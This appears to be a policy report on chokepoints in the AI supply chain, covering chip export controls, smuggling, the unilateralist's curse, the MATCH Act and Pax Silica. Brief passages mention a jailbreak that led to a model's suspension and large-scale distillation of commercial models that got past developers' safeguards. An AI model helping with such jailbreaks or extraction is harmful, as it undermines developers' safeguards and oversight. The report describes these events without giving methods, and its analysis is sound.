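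Amir and Gama prove, without assuming straight-line demand, that adding another required part raises the total price and reduces sales, combined profits and social welfare. They also give historical examples. At some point between 800 and 1800, 79 places along the Rhine collected tolls, and around 1400 the tolls on the Seine often made shipping cost more than the goods on board.

The legal scholar Michael Heller named the wider problem in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). He defines an anticommons as a resource with many owners who can each exclude others, so people use it too little. A commons has the opposite problem, because nobody can exclude anyone and people overuse it. Heller's example of an anticommons was Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods.

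Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, turned this into a formal model mathematically the same as Cournot's. They imagine a car park where drivers need both a green permit from one owner and a red permit from another to enter. As the number of permit issuers grows, the number of cars falls towards zero.

Nvidia's H200 chips needed two such permits, one from Washington and one from Beijing, which is why so many sat unused in Hong Kong. China's unofficial market in these chips plays the same role as Moscow's kiosks.

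Cournot's result is weaker when the parties can negotiate. Spulber (2016), in *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining*, models sellers who offer supply terms and then bargain with each producer. In this model, output is the same as under a single owner, and total input prices are lower than a single owner would charge. Chip industry companies negotiate with their customers, so the stacked markups may be smaller than the comparison of 0.8 with 0.5 suggests. Governments also bargain, as in the Busan truce, but a government that refuses a sale on security grounds may not accept any price. The Cournot effect also matters little for minerals such as gallium, because they are a small share of a product's cost.

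A single owner creates a different danger, foreclosure, in which a company that controls a necessary input denies it to rivals. Akimitsu treats foreclosure as the way a concentrated layer gains power over the layers that depend on it. For example, a cloud company that also trains models could refuse to rent computing to a competing developer. Cournot's single owner has no such rivals to exclude, so his model shows the benefit of combining control but leaves out one of the main drawbacks.

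### Controls that are only as strong as the loosest holder

Keeping something from a user who has several routes to it is what economists call a weakest-link good. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) defines this as a public good whose total supply equals the smallest individual contribution. If three countries stop 90% of illegal shipments and a fourth stops 30%, smugglers who know this will use the fourth, so raising the other three countries' rate to 95% would add nothing. Under the opposite rule, best-shot, the largest contribution sets the total, as when one laboratory's discovery serves everyone.

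Hirshleifer's result is fairly encouraging for joint controls. People usually contribute too little to public goods because they can rely on others, but the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule, since anyone who contributes less can also lower their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As the theory predicts, people relied on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under best-shot.

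This reasoning assumes that everyone wants the good. Countries that profit from hosting Chinese customers may not share Washington's view of the danger. A host government that enforces the rules loosely might lose nothing it values, unless the United States threatens the host's chip supply. Physical limits can make a control stronger than its weakest part. A port with weak inspections can handle only so many servers, and a smuggler needs buyers with enough electricity to run them.

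### When the most mistaken estimate decides

So far, the holders have differed in their interests or in how well they enforce a rule. Problems can arise even when everyone has the same good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors, any of whom can take a step that affects them all. The step has a true value V for the common good, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and each acts if its own estimate is above zero. If V is negative, the step still happens whenever one actor makes a large enough mistake. With N actors, independent errors and F as the cumulative distribution of those errors, the probability is

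1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose a harmful step has a true value of V = −1, and each actor's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An actor deciding alone would take the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it rises to about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. No actor is biased or selfish, but the step goes ahead if the most optimistic actor favours it, and that actor's estimate tends to be too high.

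Publishing a model's weights fits this description closely. If five developers hold similar models and four judge publication too dangerous, the fifth can still publish, and nobody can recall the copies. A national law reduces the number of independent actors. If the American and Chinese governments each decided for all their own developers, the same harmful release would happen 29% of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the government with the most favourable view will allow what the others forbid.

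The model works in reverse for cut-offs, because an AI service continues only while every necessary holder keeps supplying it. The most alarmed holder therefore decides whether it continues. If continued supply is worth +1 and five holders judge it with the same errors as before, at least one will wrongly stop it 58% of the time. In June 2026 the US government considered Amazon's jailbreak more serious than Anthropic did, and its order took Fable offline. The government may still have been right, because the curse describes a tendency across many decisions and doesn't show whether any one of them was wrong.

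Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when others can reverse the step, though the parties may waste resources undoing each other's decisions. Fable's suspension, for example, was temporary. A harmful publication cannot be reversed, so a mistaken release can do much more harm than a mistaken suspension.

One remedy is for each actor to demand stronger evidence before acting when others could also act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case in which the action's true value and each actor's error in estimating it both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each actor should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. A developer that knows three competitors have similar weights should therefore be more cautious about publishing its own than if no one else could publish.

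The model leaves out motives. Some holders cut off supply to gain an advantage over a rival, and sharing information would not change their minds. When several officials rely on one test report, they would also disagree less often, but their errors would be less independent than the formula assumes, so they could all be wrong together.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the argument that unilateral action has historically done more good than harm, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access presumably disapproved. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept unilateral action too rare in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, mainly argues that such action has been beneficial overall.

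For open weights, much of this dispute depends on whether a typical release does more good than harm. If it does, having many possible publishers helps, because a few overcautious developers cannot prevent the release.

### From banned machines to older ones

If users can replace what they lose, restrictions should push them to the next-best alternative. There is evidence of this at several layers. For example, Chinese chipmakers switched from EUV to DUV machines.

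They still depended on ASML after the switch, because it makes both, so the Dutch government could extend its licensing to the substitute. IO+ reports that FDD Action, an advocacy group in Washington, now calls DUV lithography the "single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain. The group supports tighter controls, so it has reason to stress how effective they could be. But a user who switches to another product from the same supplier clearly remains exposed to the same holder of control.

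### From bought chips to smuggled and rented ones

Estimates of chip smuggling differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they count different things. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The Institute for Progress assumed 276,000 for 2026, or 4% of American chip companies' planned production. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). Epoch AI measures computing power, so one newer chip can count as several H100s.

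The research firm SemiAnalysis used electrical power instead. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that the firm estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, which would be more than 1.5 million chips if each were rated at 1,000 watts. US officials' estimate appears to be lower. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that they believe China has obtained at least 115,000 restricted processors.

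Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the company said recent court cases showed diversion of less than half of one per cent, and it cited tens of millions of its processors in approved countries. Half of one per cent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, which is close to the officials' minimum. That is a tiny share of Nvidia's output, but it could supply several large data centres in China. Court cases also cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, and Nvidia has an interest in a low figure.

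Prosecutions confirm that large shipments occur. The US Justice Department has brought about six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, and one alleges that employees of a server company sent $510 million worth of servers to China through intermediaries. An allegation of that size makes the lowest estimates of total smuggling hard to defend, but it doesn't establish whether the highest ones are right.

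The Institute for Progress estimated that smuggling and remote access together supplied nearly half of China's AI computing power. Chinese buyers would have had much less reason to use either route had they been able to buy the best chips openly. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that the US and Chinese governments both now restrict lawful sales. Smugglers seek approval from neither government, so companies that obey the rules can face more vetoes than those that evade them.

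The remote-access rule of November 2026 narrows one of these routes. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. It is now trying to rent more computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, sources told Reuters in a story published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The US rule also covers data centres in Europe, so they can serve Moonshot lawfully only below the threshold or with a licence. Of the two options, only Chinese chips do not depend on American hardware.

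### From training to distillation

A developer with too few chips can avoid some of the training work by distilling a stronger model, which means training on its outputs. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has said that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture. Anthropic's count measures the activity it detected, but not how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

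Distillation can replace only part of the computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Lin that it mainly helps with post-training, which refines how a finished model handles particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities, still needs many chips. Limits on distillation should therefore slow updates to existing models first, and limits on rented computing should delay the next generation.

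Developers' defences against distillation are also a weakest-link good. As OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, GSMinfo reports. The safeguards still slowed Moonshot's development, according to a person familiar with the company.

### From closed models to open weights

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative sends users to places where nobody can monitor them. People can now run compressed open-weight models on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can see what they do. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, the only choices may be a foreign company's hosted model or a small open one.

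The evidence for this kind of displacement is weaker than for chips. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools. These were company bans on public AI services, which were not necessarily open models.

Chinese open-weight models led usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, shortly after Fable's suspension. But Akimitsu's figures come from a single day, so they cannot show whether the suspension changed anyone's behaviour. Users may have chosen those models for their price.

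### Whether a leaky control is still worth having

Supporters of controls can accept all this and still argue that a control doesn't need to close every route. Users normally take the cheapest route first, so closing it forces them onto one that is slower, more expensive or less reliable. Sellers in China have asked up to $3 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, which costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to 24 часа's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*. At that price, the money that buys 100 servers in the United States would buy 18 in China, though well-connected buyers may pay less.

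Substitutes can also fail. DeepSeek postponed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, says Nvidia's chips are no longer the only way to build a leading model, but that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering.

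The clearest evidence of delay comes from the two Chinese developers in the Reuters story. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source said the model was late partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the new computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

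Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, because capacity inside China could not replace it. A person familiar with its operations estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027, about six months later than usual.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. The computing rule cannot explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when the rule took effect on 19 November. The licence requirement does not apply to existing data-centre customers until February, so most of the delay that sources attribute to the rule is still a forecast. There is stronger evidence that the safeguards against distillation cause delays, since sources say they have already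 slowed both companies.

Delay also has a drawback for the country that imposes it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company profits from sales to China, has long warned that restrictions encourage Chinese competitors, and events partly support him. DeepSeek is now training its next flagship model on Huawei processors, little more than a year after its earlier attempt failed. Chan told Lin that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that domestic chips could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

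## Why no body coordinates the controls, and how alliances try to

Chinese factories make Huawei's AI processors on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Each of the three governments decides under its own law what to license, and those decisions partly determine how soon Huawei's processors can replace Nvidia's. No international body can overrule them, or make any government consult others before it cuts off machines, chips, minerals or models. The three governments aligned some of their controls through private talks in 2023. The US Congress is now close to passing a bill that would force the Netherlands and Japan to match the remaining US controls.

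### What the existing forums can do

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), the nearest thing to a joint licensing authority, operated from 1950 to 1994. Its members eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, for a total of 17. They kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. A government that wanted to allow the sale of a sensitive item had to bring the case to the committee in Paris, where any member could block it.

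No treaty backed COCOM, so the veto worked only while members chose to respect it. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter embargo that the committee applied to China, and other members followed. The United States separately threatened, through a 1951 law, to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods.

COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has operated since 1996. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes it as a 42-member regime for dual-use technology. Members agree on a common control list, but each government decides whether to license a sale, and no member can veto another's decision. If one member refuses to sell a sensitive item and another then approves an essentially identical sale, the second has to tell the others but can still go ahead.

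Changes to the list need the consensus of all members, including Russia. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, other members have found it hard to agree on updates. In 2024 several of them, including the United States, Britain and Canada, added controls on quantum computers and chipmaking technology through national law instead.

The lithography entry shows how the list can miss an important machine. It covers any scanner whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes every EUV machine. It covers other scanners only if their minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) is 45 nanometres or less, where

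MRF = K × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant, set at 0.35 in the list. ASML's best DUV machines, immersion scanners, use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35. Their MRF is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. This puts them outside the limit, even though Chinese factories can make advanced chips with them. The Dutch government therefore had to use a national rule to control them in 2023.

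At the model layer, government testing bodies have had an international network since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The testing bodies compare methods and run joint exercises. The network cannot order a developer to withhold a model or require a government to show its evidence before withdrawing one.

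The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel may summarise evidence on civilian AI but may not prescribe policy. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. That position is also an obstacle to proposals for a new global agency.

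| Forum | Power over a holder | Layers covered | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1950–1994 | One member could block another's sale, without treaty force | Machines, computers, materials | China, the Soviet bloc, neutral states |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | None | Machines, electronics, some software and materials | China, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, the Emirates |
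| Network of AI testing bodies, since 2024 | None | Models | China, Taiwan and most other countries |
| UN panel and dialogue, since 2025 | None | Civilian AI in general | Military AI |

None of the three current forums deals with countries refusing to supply refined minerals or with rented computing. China, which has the most control over refined minerals and is the main target of US rules on rented computing, takes part only in the UN's work.

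### Why governments keep the decision to themselves

A joint control can harm one country much more than another and benefit it less. According to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), European governments do not share the American interest in holding back Chinese AI, and Europe gains when Chinese developers compete with closed American models. Yet the Netherlands' leading technology company would lose a large part of its sales under such controls, and the country could face retaliation for a policy that others designed. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies lost supplies too.

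Commercial rivalry makes allies suspicious of each other's motives. American toolmakers compete with Japanese ones and want their rivals to follow the same rules. A Dutch or Japanese official may reasonably ask whether a proposed control would weaken China's military or mainly help the American toolmaker Applied Materials.

Much of the evidence behind the controls is secret. In 2019, before the licence for ASML's first EUV sale to China lapsed, American officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment, according to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion newsletter. The United States can share intelligence this way with one trusted ally, but not in a forum that includes Russia. Is-informed letters also make coordination harder, because an allied government may first learn of an American restriction from a company's report to its investors.

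A government can also be divided. When European officials complained about Congress's bill on chipmaking machines, the White House replied that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Earlier in the year the Commerce Department had shut off Anthropic's models without interagency review, and in November it issued a remote-access rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed. A foreign government negotiating with one part of Washington cannot be sure that the others will keep to the deal.

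The European Union has a similar problem, because the European Commission runs trade policy while member states license exports. The Commission can object to an American law on behalf of 27 countries, but it cannot offer the United States a common European control in exchange. The Dutch government has been trying since 2023 to persuade the other member states to adopt its restrictions.

### The understanding of 2023

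In January 2023, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington on chipmaking machines but did not publish a text. The United States had already imposed its own controls in October 2022. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes these as coordinated with the other two countries, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that the United States acted first and gave its allies time to catch up. The dates fit ChinaTalk's account better, since Japan's licensing rule took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch one in September.

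Each government kept control of its own licences. In 2024, Washington handed the Dutch the licensing of two older models of DUV lithography machines, which Amuse on X cites as proof that allies can align without an act of Congress.

But the allies never aligned their rules on servicing. As of 2026, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including types of machine that the companies are no longer allowed to sell there. US rules forbid American toolmakers to do the same. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two countries broke a promise or never made one, because the terms of the agreement are secret.

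Negotiation also gave buyers time. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. This means China acquired much of its DUV equipment after the three governments had agreed to restrict the best of it. The increase is not a measure of evasion, because many of those machines make ordinary chips.

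### How the MATCH Act would force alignment

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a legal deadline for allies to match US controls. US officials would first list the machines that China cannot make well for itself and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips, then ask allied governments to adopt equivalent controls on both. At the deadline, US officials would have to certify to Congress that every ally had complied or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to impose American controls on machines from the countries named.

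US rules usually exempt a foreign product sold to China if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. A €60 million scanner with €6 million of these parts is therefore exempt, but the bill would cover any foreign product with even one. It would also cover the scanner if it contained chips designed or made with American technology, as under the foreign direct product rule.

The bill would also let officials restrict the American components of a foreign machine. This may work better than a legal claim over the finished product, since ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California for ASML's scanners. ChinaTalk says a toolmaker that defied the rule could in theory face fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology. Cutting off ASML's American technology would hurt American companies too, because TSMC cannot make Nvidia's chips without ASML's scanners.

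The bill contains two restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. One bars certain machines, notably immersion DUV scanners, from China, whoever the buyer is. The other bars sales, spare parts and technical support to facilities of Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong. It would cover any new subsidiary of these companies automatically, whereas officials have to assess each new affiliate before adding it to the Entity List.

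Congress has worked on several versions of the bill. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in April, gave allies 150 days. It required officials to refuse licences for servicing, which it defined to include remote work such as software updates, training and troubleshooting. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then voted 36 to 8 for a replacement, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The replacement allows 240 days and requires a licence for servicing but does not explicitly direct officials to refuse one. It also requires the Commerce Department to send is-informed letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers when the controls begin.

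The Senate's version keeps the shorter deadline but adds two conditions. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department would have to act only if diplomacy had been exhausted and further delay would materially undermine US national security.

| | House bill as introduced | House committee text | Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|
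| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing at listed Chinese factories | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence | Licence, with a policy of refusal |
| If the president signed on 20 December 2026, first deadline | 19 May 2027 | 17 August 2027 | 19 May 2027 |
| Deadline with the full extension | 17 August 2027 | 16 October 2027 | 17 August 2027 |

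An ally that complied could keep its own licensing system, and the United States could then lift its controls on that country's machines. But both House texts require US officials to restore those controls within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules. The committee text covers an ally's licensing practices as well as its written law, so American officials would be judging how Dutch officials decide individual licence applications.

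ChinaTalk stresses that the controls would be hard to reverse because a future president could not drop them without Congress. However, both House texts expire after five years.

### The case for the bill

Rep. Michael Baumgartner, the lead House sponsor of a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, says he wants the United States and its allies to "move in lockstep" to close gaps (Rep. Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). The sponsors also appeal to fairness. Rep. Goodlander's office promises that controls will apply uniformly to American and allied companies (*Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). American toolmakers now give up servicing income that their foreign competitors still earn. ChinaTalk puts this income at up to 25% of a company's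 revenue.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market, IO+ reports.

The servicing provision is the most powerful part of the bill because China already has the machines. According to one estimate in Hindustan Times, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV scanners, more than double the number at the end of 2023. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough scanners for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would have little effect on those companies before 2029.

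When Chinese factories make advanced chips on DUV machines, only about 40% of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. The factories need to process twice as many wafers for the same output, so they lose more when a machine stops. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines could stop working within a year without foreign support, while IO+ expects yields to decline within 12 to 18 months.

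ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could stay and do the same work for a Chinese employer. Spare parts would be harder to get. A DUV scanner needs a new laser when the old one wears out, and the bill does not make clear whether an independent supplier such as Japan's Gigaphoton could still deliver one. The Chinese company RSLaser might fill the gap, and unauthorised part makers are common. If the bill works, it will probably be by restricting parts, because Chinese engineers already know how to maintain the scanners.

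### The Dutch objection and ASML's exposure

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June and rejected it publicly in November. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. The government accepts that some machines need controls but wants to judge applications case by case under Dutch law.

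Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are based there. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He privately asked the ministers to moderate their tone to avoid a reaction in Washington, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports.

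ASML already depends less on China than it did. Chinese customers provided 29.1% of its €32.7 billion in net sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion. IO+ gives 33%, perhaps because it used ASML's separate breakdown of machine sales. In late 2026 ASML expected China's share to be about 20% for the year. ASML (2026) reported net sales of €9.3 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and 20% of that would be roughly €1.9 billion.

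ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. This seems too much for servicing alone, because 15% of 2025 revenue is €4.9 billion, several times the usual estimate of ASML's service income in China. Dassen may have been including lost machine sales. Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials earn an even larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does.

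Opponents add that Chinese sales pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead. The bill would also affect much more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

The Dutch have a precedent for resisting. In 1982 the Reagan administration imposed sanctions to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration lifted the sanctions within five months. ASML's position is weaker because it needs American components for everything it makes, not just its Chinese orders. It could also face penalties in China under the April 2026 decrees for breaking its service contracts.

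### Where the bill stood on 5 December 2026

The MATCH Act was not law on 5 December, but it had passed its last major obstacle in committee. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

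The final text was not yet public. People familiar with it told Eastland that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. How much that change matters depends on how officials review the applications. Hindustan Times reports that allies will get eight months, which matches the 240 days in the House committee's text.

The defence bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. The ban would partly address the Dutch complaint that Washington restricts ASML while making exceptions for Nvidia, though Nvidia could still apply to sell the weaker H200.

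Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten was preparing to appeal directly to Congress over the MATCH Act, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). He also planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, answered "no" when Politico asked whether he would soften it for European industry. Japanese companies had the impression that the sponsors might give way on some of its broader provisions.

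Even if the bill passes, the administration will decide how strictly to enforce it. Reiners thinks Trump, who wants good relations with President Xi, could decline to apply the toughest parts. ASML would then depend on each president's preferences.

### Pax Silica

While Congress prepared to compel US allies, the State Department tried to attract them by launching Pax Silica in December 2025, a partnership covering the whole AI stack, from minerals and energy to chips and models. According to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026), the partnership's founding declaration calls for joint investment, fewer "coercive dependencies" and protection of sensitive technology. The declaration is not binding.

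Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Atlantic Council, however, counts eleven original signatories. By 25 June 2026, membership had grown to 20 countries and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Members included India, Germany, Kazakhstan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands, which had joined without signing the declaration. Italy signed on 31 July. Taiwan is only an observer, so the government with the most direct authority over TSMC is not a full member.

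Members gain mainly through investment and easier trade. At least three have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds. In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, announced Pax Pass, which would give members' AI goods faster, pre-approved passage through Panama. Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". These benefits may help members build alternatives to Chinese refineries, but they do not commit a member to match anyone else's export controls.

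On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today printed in full. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and Germany, whose governments are responsible for ASML's scanners and their optics, did not sign.

The declaration defines two things that members should protect. Sensitive technologies are those whose theft or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give a military advantage or undue economic leverage over the members. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, networks and energy systems that AI supply chains need. Members also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department's announcement proposes five:

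- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation across the AI stack
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The text recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not oblige anyone to provide it. It also reaffirms cooperation on enforcing members' "respective policies", so each government keeps its own controls and decides when to apply them. The ten allies have no duty to share information about refused licences, suspicious buyers or planned restrictions. Wassenaar's members, including Russia, have to report more to each other than these allies do.

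Nothing in the declaration stops one member from cutting off another. One passage notes the importance of coordinated efforts against "economic coercion" and supply-chain disruptions, and a member could cite it against another member because it does not say that the coercion must come from outside the group. But the passage does not define coercion, require notice before a cut-off, or give the injured member a way to complain.

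Singapore learned this within a day, when the US Commerce Department announced on 16 November its new licence requirement for AI chips going to Singapore and four other countries. The United Arab Emirates, another signatory, had easier access because of a separate deal with the United States.

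## Tracking chips and attaching conditions to their use

The new US licences for AI chips going to Singapore and four other countries cover shipments, but a buyer may resell a chip or rent it out years later. A government can regulate resale and rental by attaching conditions to the licence, and companies can repeat those conditions in their contracts with each other. Someone also has to be able to check that the final user follows them.

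### How a condition passes down the supply chain

A chip may change hands several times before anyone uses it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe Nvidia's sales channels in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. The rest buy through a few large distributors, which usually supply many more small resellers. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so for a condition on a chip's use to bind the final buyer, every seller has to include it in the contract with the next buyer.

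US export law applies even to companies that have no contract with Nvidia. US officials can fine a foreign reseller of American chips that breaks the rules, although a criminal case requires an arrest and often extradition. Nvidia and the server makers are liable after a resale only if they knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips. They must ask questions if an order looks suspicious, and they may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. Even so, the companies with the best records of chip sales have limited liability for what happens to the chips afterwards.

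### The nine certifications for the H200

The January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China extends the conditions of a chip licence to the data centre and the model. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security nine certifications.

| | What the exporter certifies or supplies | Main source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Units shipped to US customers, and the chip's specifications | Exporter |
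| 2 | Exports will not delay US orders or use chipmaking capacity that US users need | Exporter and chipmaker |
| 3 | Sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of US sales | Exporter |
| 4 | No military, weapons-related or blacklisted users, including over a network | Buyer |
| 5 | How the buyer screens its own customers | Buyer |
| 6 | Names of remote users from China, Russia and six other places | Buyer |
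| 7 | Limits on what cloud companies and their customers do with trained models | Buyer and its customers |
| 8 | Physical security at the buyer's site | Buyer |
| 9 | An independent US laboratory will test every shipment | Laboratory |

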